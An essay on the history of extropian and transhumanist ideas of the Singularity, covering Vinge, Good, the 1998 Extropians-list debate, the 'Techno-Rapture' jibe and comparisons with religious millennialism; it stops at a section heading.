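# The Techno-Rapture, the Spike and other extropian and transhumanist versions of the Singularity

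## The extropians and the idea of a Singularity

The Singularity, as futurists use the word, is a predicted time when technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot go on as before. The extropians, a small circle of mostly libertarian technological optimists, were among the people who argued about it most persistently in the 1990s. They gathered around a magazine and an email list, and they hoped to live indefinitely, raise their own intelligence and spread into space. They agreed that progress was speeding up but disagreed about where that would lead. Some expected a deliverance from the human condition, which they half-jokingly called the "Techno-Rapture". Others expected a machine that would redesign itself beyond human reach, or a date past which nobody could foresee anything. Max More, who co-founded the movement, doubted there would be a Singularity at all.

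### Who the extropians were

More was a philosophy student who had moved from Britain to Los Angeles to take a doctorate. According to *The Extropian Creed*, he and a friend, Tom Morrow, published 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* in August/September 1988. The magazine covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and alternative social systems. They started an email list in 1991, founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 and launched a website in 1996, which absorbed the paper magazine a year later. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher from the same milieu, writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that the email list was perhaps the most important part of the Institute's work, because many people first met these ideas there. He concedes that the quality of postings on such lists varied ("putting it mildly"). The Institute's *Extro Conferences* lists meetings from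 1994 to 2005. Its board closed the organisation in 2006 and declared the mission "essentially completed".

Both founders had chosen their names. More had grown up as Max O'Connor and wanted a name that would remind him to keep improving. The word "extropy" was also invented, as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, preserves More's definition of it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. Nobody could put a number on this, and the word worked more as a slogan than as a quantity. Journalists enjoyed the extropians' style. The Observer (1995) described a handshake in which two people link hands and reach upwards, and the greeting "Upward and Outward!" The Ottawa Citizen (1995) listed the movement's influences as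 Ayn Rand, the economist Friedrich Hayek, chaos theory, Nietzsche, comic books and science fiction.

The creed consisted of five principles, whose initials spell "Best do it so!" The first three below are worded as in *The Extropian Principles*, as sent to the email list in July 1996. The last two follow the wording in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles of Extropy*, which collects the historic versions.

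- **Boundless Expansion:** seeking more intelligence and wisdom, an unlimited lifespan, and an end to political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, with expansion into the universe.
- **Self-Transformation:** continual moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement through reason, personal responsibility and experiment.
- **Dynamic Optimism:** positive expectations as a fuel for action.
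- **Intelligent Technology:** using technology to get past the limits of biological heritage, culture and environment.
- **Spontaneous Order:** decentralised, voluntary coordination in place of direction from above.

The libertarian strand is evident in the principle of Spontaneous Order, which Krieger and colleagues tie to evolution. They argue that progress needs both variation and selection, and that conservatives dislike the variation (new ideas, cultures and identities), while modern liberals dislike the selection because they will not let anyone fail. More later moved away from this strand and replaced Spontaneous Order with "Open Society". He also renamed two other principles and added Self-Direction and Rational Thinking, so the initials no longer spelled anything.

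No version of the principles mentions a Singularity. In Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More explains that he did not mean them to specify particular beliefs, technologies or policies. So an extropian could expect a Singularity in ten years, in a hundred or never. Forste's list of the marks of an extropian includes disagreeing with another extropian on at least one point.

Extropianism was one branch of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Farman (2022) points out in *Transhumanism* that Huxley called for techniques of spiritual development and did not discuss machines. Bostrom credits More with first defining transhumanism in its modern sense. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the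 World Transhumanist Association, partly to include people from across the political spectrum and partly to make the movement academically respectable. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members.

The extropians use "posthuman" to mean a future being, descended from or made by humans, whose abilities far exceed those of any present person. This differs from posthumanism in cultural theory, whose proponents, as Farman describes them, deny that humans ever stood apart from the rest of nature as its masters.

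### The technologies they counted on

The extropians used "artificial intelligence" to mean a machine that could reason about anything a person can, first at a human level and then above it. No such machine existed in the 1990s, and early AI researchers had already been too optimistic about when one would arrive.

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects atom by atom, using programmable machines called assemblers. The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that the laws of physics allow manufacturing at this scale, and K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The extropians' favourite argument for it was that biology already does something similar. A bacterium is a machine made of molecules, and some bacteria copy themselves in fifteen minutes. If engineers could do as well, Krieger and colleagues expected desktop factories that could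 build almost anything, including more desktop factories, and robots small enough to enter a cell and repair its DNA. Bostrom adds that the technology could also be used to build huge arsenals quickly. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley held that non-biological assemblers of this kind are impossible. Bostrom replied in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he admitted that little of the billions then being spent on "nanotechnology" was funding anything like an assembler.

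Uploading means copying a mind from a brain into a computer that then runs it. Bostrom sets out three steps:

1. Scan a particular brain in enough detail, for instance by slicing it thinly and feeding the slices to automatic microscopes.
2. Work out from the scan how the neurons connect, and combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves.
3. Run the whole structure on a powerful computer.

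If memory and personality lie in the connections between neurons, as Krieger and colleagues argue, the running program should have the person's memories and character. Transhumanists disagree about whether it would *be* the person. Some extropians preferred a gradual route, in which tiny computers replace the neurons one at a time and the person stays conscious throughout. They expected an uploaded mind to think hundreds or thousands of times faster than a brain.

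Life extension, the effort to slow or stop ageing, was the most personal of these hopes, and cryonics was the fallback if it came too late. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, launched the idea in 1962. He proposed freezing people at death and keeping them in liquid nitrogen until medicine could repair both the freezing damage and whatever had killed them. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, nevertheless argued for cryonics with a table of four outcomes. If you sign up and cryonics works, you live; in the other three cases you are dead, as you would have been anyway. The table leaves out the price and the odds, and a later editor of the FAQ noted that it closely resembles Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

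These technologies were linked, which helps to explain why a Singularity mattered so much to people who were also paying for cryonics. Nanotechnology would supply the scanners and computers for uploading and the tools to repair frozen patients. A machine far more intelligent than any human could develop nanotechnology quickly. Anyone who stayed alive, or frozen, until the first breakthrough might therefore benefit from the others soon afterwards.

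### How the word reached them

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, opens with two early statements of the idea. One is in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The evidence for von Neumann's view is thus a sentence in Ulam's recollection, which mentions neither intelligent machines nor a date.

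In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The argument depends largely on Good's definition, which guarantees that the machine designs better than its makers but does not establish how much better the next machine will be or how long the work will take.

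Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word to machine intelligence. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a short piece about it in the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints a passage from the piece, in which Vinge wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that to set a story more than a century ahead, a writer now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In 2001, Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both men thought the outcome would be unknowable, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans.

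The extropians met the word "Singularity" largely through fiction. Their FAQ credits Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, in which mankind vanishes after a period of very rapid progress, and its list of ten basic books includes Marc Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*. In Stiegler's story, published in a magazine in 1989, the Singularity comes when change is so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. That definition concerns the pace of change and doesn't mention superhuman minds. Vinge's fuller essay of 1993 gave the extropians a firmer basis for argument, but by then the word had several meanings.

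### What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a usable value, often because it runs off to infinity. Take the formula 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is some fixed date. Ten years before T its value is 0.1, one year before it is 1, and about four days before it is roughly 100. At T itself the formula would divide by zero, so it has no value. Exponential growth behaves differently. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous, but it remains finite on every date in the calendar. (Von Neumann's adjective, if Ulam remembered it correctly, also has a technical meaning. Near an *essential* singularity a function swings through practically every possible value, however close one looks.)

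General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, puts a singularity at the centre of a black hole, where matter would have to occupy no volume. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains that the equations cease to give physically meaningful results there. A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary from inside which no light or other signal can reach an outside observer. The two are easy to confuse, and a contributor to Science 2.0 finds the same confusion among transhumanists, some of whom use "singularity" for a point where a quantity such as computing speed becomes infinite, and others for a threshold beyond which we cannot see. Vinge's comparison in *Omni* refers to the centre of the black hole, but the impenetrability he wanted to convey belongs more naturally to the horizon.

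Vinge later explained that by "singularity" he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. Sandberg complains that people take the word literally, observe that nothing physical can be infinite, and dismiss the whole subject for that reason.

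### The debate of 1998

Most discussion of the Singularity in these circles wandered. The economist Robin Hanson, a regular on the Extropians list, tried to focus it by asking people to criticise Vinge's concept. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people, including himself, to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each of them. Vinge, the commenters and anyone else who wished to join in debated the concept on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

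The thirteen were the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson, Peter McCluskey, More, the physicist Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg (then a neuroscience student in Sweden), Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI. Those who did not comment included Good himself, Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. The debate is therefore good evidence of what extropians and people close to them thought, but much weaker evidence of how specialists outside that circle would have received the idea.

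Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that, once it exists, progress will be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances were. He found the replies odd because Hanson's commenters mostly accepted that machines could match human minds, which people elsewhere usually doubted, and instead attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

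In the open discussion, from which Hanson kept 15 posts, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued to argue over whether humans could understand posthumans. Hanson was not pleased with the result. In *Singularity*, a message to the list, he conceded ("Uncle") that he had wrongly assumed Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold a discussion together. He now thought Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This verdict on the debate is too harsh. The contributions clarified several positions that had been vague, and they were still of enough interest fifteen years later to appear in an anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*, as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

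### Sandberg's three versions and the ones he left out

Sandberg had meanwhile tried to sort the meanings. In Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, an entry on his own website, he admitted that the word had no clear definition. His comment in Hanson's debate dealt with another subject, the spread of technology between rich and poor, and it was Broderick who reported his division there:

- **The Transcension.** People become more than human, by augmentation or uploading, and change into something completely different and unknowable. This is the sober name for the Techno-Rapture.
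- **The Inflexion Point.** Progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the Singularity is the moment when the curve is steepest. Afterwards progress slows. The Extropians' FAQ adopts this definition.
- **The Wall, or Prediction Horizon.** After a certain date, present-day people cannot predict or understand much of what happens. Vinge told Broderick that this was part of what he had wanted the word to convey.

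The Transcension is a change in what people are, the Inflexion Point is a feature of a curve, and the Wall is a limit on what we can know. Any one of them could happen without the others. Bostrom made a similar point in the debate. He asked whether there would have been a Singularity if progress became almost vertical and superintelligence arrived, but the outcome proved quite predictable, or whether Vinge would have been wrong about one. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

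The obvious gap in this division is that it has no separate category for Good's self-improving machine. Sandberg filled it in his 2009 survey, which lists nine meanings of "Singularity" and identifies three major groups among them: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. The Transcension no longer appears by name. The closest meaning on the list is a "phase transition", in which posthumans or artificial intelligences may succeed humanity. The list also includes literally infinite progress, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible.

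The extropians' own arguments involve three more versions of the Singularity, besides the Transcension, the Inflexion Point and the Wall. Broderick's Spike is named after the shape of a graph of progress that turns almost straight up. Yudkowsky's version follows Good and starts from a "seed AI", a program of modest ability that repeatedly improves its own design. In More's alternative, the Surge, change becomes much faster than anything in history but never breaks with the past, because even a superintelligence would have to work with slower people, companies and machines.

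## The Techno-Rapture: the Singularity as transcendence

The name "Techno-Rapture" appears as a synonym for the Singularity in *Godling's Glossary*, a joke dictionary by David Victor de Transend. He defines the Singularity as a black hole "in the Extropian worldview" whose gravity lets no light fall on whatever lies beyond it. The definition mocks extropians by placing the black hole in their thinking rather than in the future. Anders Sandberg quoted the entry at the top of the Singularity page on his website, Transhuman Page. A godling is a minor god, and "de Transend" is presumably a pun on "transcend".

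Sandberg gives no date for the entry and does not explain who de Transend was. People on the Extropians list knew the Glossary by 2 December 1996, when Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, quoted its definition of a transhuman from memory: "A human staring into a magnifying glass." The name de Transend looks like a pseudonym. Its initials match "dV/dt", the tag David Krieger used for his answers in the FAQ by Krieger and colleagues, so Krieger may have written the Glossary, but this is a guess based only on the initials. It is not known whether de Transend invented "Techno-Rapture" or picked it up in conversation.

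The joke was already common by then. On the same day as Yudkowsky's message, Forste (1996) complained in *Singularity-worship* about the way people were discussing "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". Yudkowsky used the name seriously in his comment for the 1998 debate, giving "the Techno-Rapture" and "Final Dawn" as other names for the stage at which machines rebuild themselves without limit. By 2002 the word had become a fictional technology in the shared science-fiction world Orion's Arm. Kazlev (2002) defines it in the entry *Technorapture* as a sudden collective rise to a higher level of mind, usually voluntary and good for everyone involved.

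### The Rapture and the Transcension

The Christian Rapture comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which he writes that Christ will descend from heaven, dead believers will rise, and living believers will be "caught up" with them in the clouds to meet him. In the nineteenth century the preacher John Nelson Darby popularised a reading in which this happens suddenly, before a period of disaster for everyone left behind. Many American evangelicals accept that reading, though most other Christians do not expect a separate event of this kind. Scholars place the Rapture within *millennialism*, the belief in a coming age of perfection. The term comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but historians also apply it to secular movements.

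Sandberg's Transcension is the version of the Singularity that most closely resembles the Rapture. Its defenders claim that death, poverty and limited intelligence are engineering problems, which can be solved without a miracle. Uploading would keep a mind going after the body fails, and a stored copy would protect it against accidents. Assemblers would end scarcity. Damien Broderick, in his comment for the debate, asked why anyone would bother to steal when they could make their own goods in a "matter-compiler". A person who can edit their own mind can keep editing it until no present-day human could understand the result.

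Members of the list had been discussing what it would cost to revive a cryonics patient. In his 1996 message, Yudkowsky, then 17, answered that it would cost nothing. He argued that technology able to repair the damage could just as easily grow a new body, and that after the Singularity all costs would be "effectively zero" anyway. He thought people should work now on intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology and AI, and leave reviving patients to the "Powers", Vinge's name for superhuman beings in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

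His evidence came from his own experience. He reported that he could not match the writer Douglas Hofstadter and kept discovering things he had missed in Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which showed him how hard a cleverer mind is to understand. He had also once spent days on a program that kept crashing, then fixed it in about fifteen minutes when his abilities were back at full strength. He wrote that magnifying this difference a few hundred times shows how quickly transhumans would solve our problems. These experiences are weak evidence for a claim about the whole of civilisation, because debugging a small program takes little besides thought, whereas curing a disease or building a factory also takes experiments, materials and time.

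It was also unclear who would enjoy the benefits. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 debate, noted that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if the change is an improvement. He called this "death forward". His solution was to give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of oneself as a process. Vinge made a similar point about immortality. He could imagine living a thousand years, even ten thousand, but to live a billion he would have to become something much greater than himself. He did not object to that, but observed that immortality was not quite the goal it had seemed. Some people who fear death would therefore not accept that the Transcension ends it.

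Yudkowsky warned readers in 1998 that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and that he did not know whether it would upgrade people or take them apart for spare atoms. He still thought it good. He reasoned that he could not work out what is ultimately good, but that far more intelligent beings would be better able to work it out and act on the answer, so it made sense to create them first. The argument holds only if moral questions have true answers that intelligence can discover and that would motivate whoever discovered them. Yudkowsky admitted that if morality is instead arbitrary and rooted in evolution, he "could be suicidally wrong".

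In late 1996, members of the list discussed an outline that ended with the Singularity providing an "Interim Meaning of Life", followed by the summary that history was about to end. Hal Finney, in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, found the outline plausible as a big picture but questioned the item about meaning. He pointed out that if we cannot understand life after the Singularity, we cannot know that it will be more meaningful.

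### The Vastening and the Omega Point

Some transhumanists hoped for more than long life and plenty. Broderick reports that Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist, used "the Vastening" for a state in which posthumans engineer space and time, create "budded" universes and rewrite the laws of physics. A budded universe would be a new region of space and time that branches off from ours. *Lexicon of Terms*, a list of transhumanist vocabulary, covers the same idea under "basement" and "baby" universes.

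This goes well beyond uploading, because an uploaded mind would run on a computer that obeys known physics, whereas nobody knows whether the laws of physics can be changed. Gregory Benford, a physicist, remarked in the debate that whoever passes through the Singularity will still have to contend with "the tough laws of the universe" and will not travel faster than light. Michael Nielsen added that some limits emerge only slowly. In 1982 two groups of researchers worked out from quantum mechanics, known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, a limit that would apply to a superintelligence as much as to us. Porter did not present any of this as doctrine. At the end of the debate he announced that he had discovered what would happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. One result was that a superintelligence would not raise humans to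 its own level.

The physicist Frank Tipler presented a doctrine that he claimed to derive from physics. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he argued that the universe will one day stop expanding and collapse. Intelligent life, he argued, will have spread everywhere by then and will control the collapse and draw energy from it, thinking faster and faster as the end approaches. This would allow infinitely many thoughts in a finite time. If each thought took half as long as the one before, for example, all of them together would take only twice as long as the first. With unlimited computing power, life could simulate everyone who has ever lived, which Tipler identified with the resurrection of the dead. He called the final state the Omega Point and identified it with God.

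The name "Omega Point" came from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, as Sandberg explained to another member of the list in *Re: Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*. Teilhard believed that thought on Earth would become ever more interconnected until it merged into a single superorganism, which he identified with Christ. Sandberg called the idea "pseudoscientific but influential". David Brin said in the 1998 debate that he had never found it very appealing, at least in the usual version, where one vast being absorbs everyone and thinks a single thought at a time. Hanson also invited Tipler to comment, but Tipler did not take part.

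Tipler's Omega Point is the most openly religious idea in this group and also the easiest to test against evidence, because it requires the universe to collapse. In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. This counts heavily against the version Tipler had published, though it does not rule out a later reversal. The Omega Point also lies billions of years away, so accepting the theory would not help anyone predict the next few decades.

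### "Singularity-worship"

Some extropians themselves thought that all this sounded religious. Forste quotes the messages that started the argument of December 1996, in which Sandberg gave his "bi-monthly reaction" that he hated "this silly meme". (On the list, a meme meant an idea that spreads from mind to mind.) Sandberg wrote that too many extropians saw the Singularity as inevitable, easy and "Destiny itself". He thought it had no more support than the Marxists' inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat, and he asked anyone who disagreed to show him a well-researched paper. Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, found the strong version of the idea more cultish than extropianism in general. He suggested treating "Singularity" as a poetic term, about as accurate as "sunrise".

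Yudkowsky replied that he understood why it looked like "religious ecstasy" to the others, but that they had never met anything smarter than themselves. He also insisted that his view was no excuse for idleness. He wanted people to create transhumans as soon as possible and leave the rest to them.

Sandberg worried about the idea's effect on people less driven than Yudkowsky. Peter McCluskey told the list that he found the idea one of the most powerful motivators possible. He reasoned that a more sudden transition makes it easier to imagine one person making the difference between a future dominated by friendly beings and one dominated by hostile beings. Sandberg (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, guessed in reply, without data, that 95% of people would instead become passive, frightened by the thought that one individual might ruin the entire future. McCluskey had also admitted that the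 idea made him more complacent about a few things, such as cryonics research. Leitl (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replied, "The harm's done, already," and asked where McCluskey would find a decent freezing procedure on his deathbed if the Singularity came late.

In August 1997 Yudkowsky conceded that the Singularity "CAN lead to passivity", although he did not claim to understand how (quoted in Sandberg 1997, *Re: Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*). The cases behind this concession are few and anecdotal, but they come from supporters of the Singularity, who had no reason to invent them.

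By the time of the 1998 debate, Sandberg had a fuller criticism, which Broderick quotes in his comment. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the versions he had distinguished because it is the most overwhelming. Many discussions stop at the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, just as believers may end an argument by invoking the will of God. The idea also takes on "eschatological overtones" too easily, sounding like a religious doctrine about the end of the world, and many people then feel helpless before an event they regard as inevitable. Yudkowsky had cut off discussion in this way in his 1996 message, where he wrote that there was no use in discussing "anything at all" that takes place in a world with transhumans in it.

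Max More wrote in the debate that the Singularity combines "ultimate technological excitement" with the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes, and that it deserved critical examination because its appeal was so strong. He then attacked the idea on economic grounds. McCluskey thought the name's mathematical flavour encouraged people with "apocalyptic tendencies" to expect everything to change in one instant. He proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension" as less likely to produce silly interpretations. Vinge liked "the transcendence" but noted that people sometimes associate the word with religious transformation.

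### Brin's history of techno-transcendentalism

David Brin, a novelist with a doctorate in physics, supplied some history. People have always imagined reaching a higher state, he wrote, and for most of history they sought it through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century some began to seek it through knowledge and skill. He called this tradition "techno-transcendentalism" and gave examples:

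- Marxists and Freudians built complex models of society or the mind and expected general happiness from applying them.
- Eugenicists hoped to improve the human animal, and genetic engineering has revived that hope.
- Enthusiasts for nuclear power in the 1950s promised energy too cheap to meter.
- Supporters of space colonies felt some of the same passion in the 1970s and 1980s.
- In the 1990s others expected ultimate freedom and privacy if everyone encrypted their messages.

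According to Brin, these movements often share a kind of contempt for contemporary society and a belief that salvation lies outside ordinary culture, which is "often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds". His list is a useful warning, since none of the technologies on it delivered what its most fervent supporters promised. But he chose only disappointments. A list of technologies that eventually did what enthusiasts hoped, such as vaccination or powered flight, would support the opposite conclusion.

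He then surprised his readers by declaring that he believed in "the high likelihood of a coming singularity", because the alternative was too awful to accept. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading to smaller and smaller groups, so either wisdom would expand rapidly or everyone was doomed. That is a reason to want a Singularity, but it does not make one more likely, and it is an odd argument to make directly after a history of people who believed in salvation because they needed it. Vinge replied that he suspected he had also come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs". He said that this does not disqualify a thinker, but that a researcher who denies having any bias is at the very least deceiving himself.

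### "Rapture for nerds"

The best-known version of the jibe is "the Rapture for nerds", which writers usually trace to the 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* by Ken MacLeod, a Scottish socialist who knew the extropians' ideas well. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* used the variant "rapture of the geeks" in a special issue on the Singularity, and in 2012 Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds*. All of these came after the Glossary, and the extropians had been making the joke about themselves at least two years before MacLeod's novel. Yudkowsky had joined in too. During the 1998 debate he wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible, which survives in Finney and colleagues. In it the Singularity reveals itself to each expert in the terms of his own profession, and the watchers of memes complain that "it seemeth but another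 apocalypse meme".

Scholars of religion took the resemblance more seriously. Robert Geraci, in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), compared the hopes of writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found in both an alienation from the present world and an expectation that people will enter a new one in purified bodies. In the modern case the new world is virtual and the purified body is a machine or a program. Geraci draws mostly on popular books, and authors who write for a wide public tend to choose their most stirring material. Posts on the extropians' email list, which include bi-monthly outbursts of irritation, seem less devout.

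In December 2012 the religion and science journal *Zygon* published several papers on transhumanism. Ronald Cole-Turner's "The Singularity and the Rapture" compared transhumanist views of the future with those of popular Christianity. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in "Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith", argued that transhumanists pursue religious goals in secular form while "endowing technology with religious significance". James Hughes, a sociologist who had led the World Transhumanist Association, argued in "The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030" that transhumanism expresses an ancient wish, found in many cultures, to transform human life socially and bodily. In his account, people before the Enlightenment could express this wish only through religious millennialism, magical medicine and spiritual practices, and Enlightenment thinkers turned it into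 practical projects.

Hughes explains the resemblance between religion and transhumanism by treating them as separate expressions of a wish older than either, while mockers see the Singularity as a religious belief in disguise. Bostrom stresses the secular side of transhumanism's ancestry and quotes a letter in which Benjamin Franklin wished he could be preserved with a few friends in a cask of Madeira and revived in some later century. Franklin wanted what a cryonics patient wants, and he expected scientific progress to provide it.

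More recent critics still find the old hopes in the AI industry. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* opens with an imagined Silicon Valley party where a guest expects a superintelligence to end poverty and scarcity and then colonise the universe. ("TESCREAL" is a critics' label for a group of movements that includes transhumanism and extropianism.) The scene shows how opponents now understand the belief, but it isn't evidence of how many people hold it.

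Literary scholars have also taken up the theme. *Beyond Extropy*, a chapter on singularity fiction, follows a chapter on "transhumanist eschatology" and begins with a line from Stross, "What if they threw the end of the world and nobody came?"

### How far the resemblance goes

Both traditions include people who set dates. The Gospel of Matthew says that nobody knows the day or the hour, but preachers have repeatedly named one. Broderick thought it "a pity" that estimates for the Spike fell so close to the dates of the millennial prophets. Yudkowsky owned T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", but he explained that this was a target and not a prediction. A target makes sense for engineers, who can work to meet it, but not for people awaiting the Rapture, who cannot bring it forward. Missing a target also would not refute the theory.

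The Singularity resembles the Rapture less closely when it comes to who will be saved. The Rapture takes believers and leaves everyone else behind. Benford also expected most of humanity not to take part in the Singularity, but nobody in the debate thought faith would decide who did. The deciding factor would be money, early access to technology or a cryonics contract. Sullivan, however, thought the rest of the human race could come along, and Yudkowsky said the Singularity would happen to everyone, for better or worse.

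The Christian Rapture and the extropian Singularity are most alike on the subject of death. Paul promises that the dead will rise and the living will be changed, and an extropian with a cryonics contract hoped for both. The extropian's new life, however, would still be subject to accidents and the laws of physics, and it would take place in this world. Broderick emphasized this last point, writing that science promises to deliver what religions had only preached as a distant reward "in another world entirely".

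Christians expect God to act, while the movement's official answer, as Humanity+ presents it, is that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable, and that people should take charge of the future instead of praying for supernatural help. This is a fair description of much of the movement, but it is less convincing for Yudkowsky's position in 1996, in which human effort ends with the creation of the Powers and they "handle everything else". When he argued that a sufficiently intelligent Power would question its goals and search for the meaning of life, Hara Ra (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, remarked that substituting "God" for "Powers" turns the thread into theology. Yudkowsky's version does rely on an outside agent, though one that people would have built and might build badly. The agent is explicit in Kazlev's fictional Technorapture, where superior minds commonly decide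 to raise the beings in their care.

The sharpest test is whether believers allow any evidence to count against them. Individual extropians differ on this more than the two traditions do. Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that every argument against the Singularity came from a "merely human mind", which would dismiss any objection, including a correct one. In 1998 Vinge, by contrast, ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely outcome and described how it could come about. The power of software might grow only with the logarithm of the power of hardware, so that each tenfold improvement in computers adds the same small step. Large projects would then keep collapsing under their own complexity. He also named signs that would point towards a Singularity, which people could look for and fail to find. They include persistent unemployment caused by technology and a shift among engineers from deterministic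 programming to methods more like biology.

Broderick had conceded from the start that the forecast was "profoundly suspect", because people have heard such prophecies before, and he asked whether it was any better than a cargo cult. His answer was that the change would come through the fallible, quarrelsome and patient work of science, whose promises do not depend on anyone's reverence. He called for "hard thinking and public dialogue" about the prospect. He also thinks wishful thinking can work on the other side, since people who tell him that life needs death to give it sweetness are, in his view, consoling themselves like prisoners who have given up hope of escape.

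He is right that a forecast does not become false by resembling a religion. Old stories about people flying had no bearing on whether aeroplanes would work. But the resemblance does affect how much weight to give to other people's belief. Sandberg complained that the idea fits "too well with our memetic receptors", meaning that human minds are ready to accept it whether or not it is true. If so, the number of intelligent people who find the Singularity convincing is weaker evidence than it would be for a dull forecast, such as one about the price of copper. Vinge applied this to himself. He felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comments, and noticed that they joined two claims that many successful ideologies have made, whether or not they were true: that the Singularity is good and that it is inevitable. Sometimes both claims are true, he added, and the only way to find out is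 to watch events and compare them with the scenarios.

Sandberg's 1996 request for a well-researched paper is therefore the right response to the Techno-Rapture. His website later listed two attempts to treat the idea more technically: Hanson's 1998 article on the economics of growth and a set of simple equations by Moravec.

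## The Singularity as a limit to prediction

People who treat the Singularity as a prediction horizon make a more modest claim than believers in the Techno-Rapture, because they describe a limit on human foresight and do not promise an escape from death or scarcity. This version comes mainly from Vernor Vinge, who arrived at it because novelists like him cannot easily write about characters far more intelligent than themselves.

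### The story Vinge could not write

In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose link to a computer makes him highly intelligent. The natural sequel would have been about a human enhanced in the same way. Vinge later recalled that when he proposed it, the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

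An author can fake some kinds of brilliance in a character by spending a month on a puzzle that she solves in a minute, or by having other characters remark on how clever she is. Neither trick helps with ideas that the author could not have in any amount of time.

Vinge turned the difficulty into a claim about history in his *Omni* piece of January 1983, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the problem by leaving the superhumans out. Some of its characters travel into the far future inside "bobbles", sealed spheres in which time stops, and come out to find the rest of humanity gone. Those who entered their bobbles last have the best machines, but even they don't know whether the others died in a war, fell to invaders or became something greater.

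For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge invented a galaxy divided into zones, each with a different physical limit on intelligence. This let him keep ordinary people in a story that contains gods. In the "Slow Zone", technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". Vinge explained in 1998 that the zones let him try out different possibilities.

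### The essay of 1993

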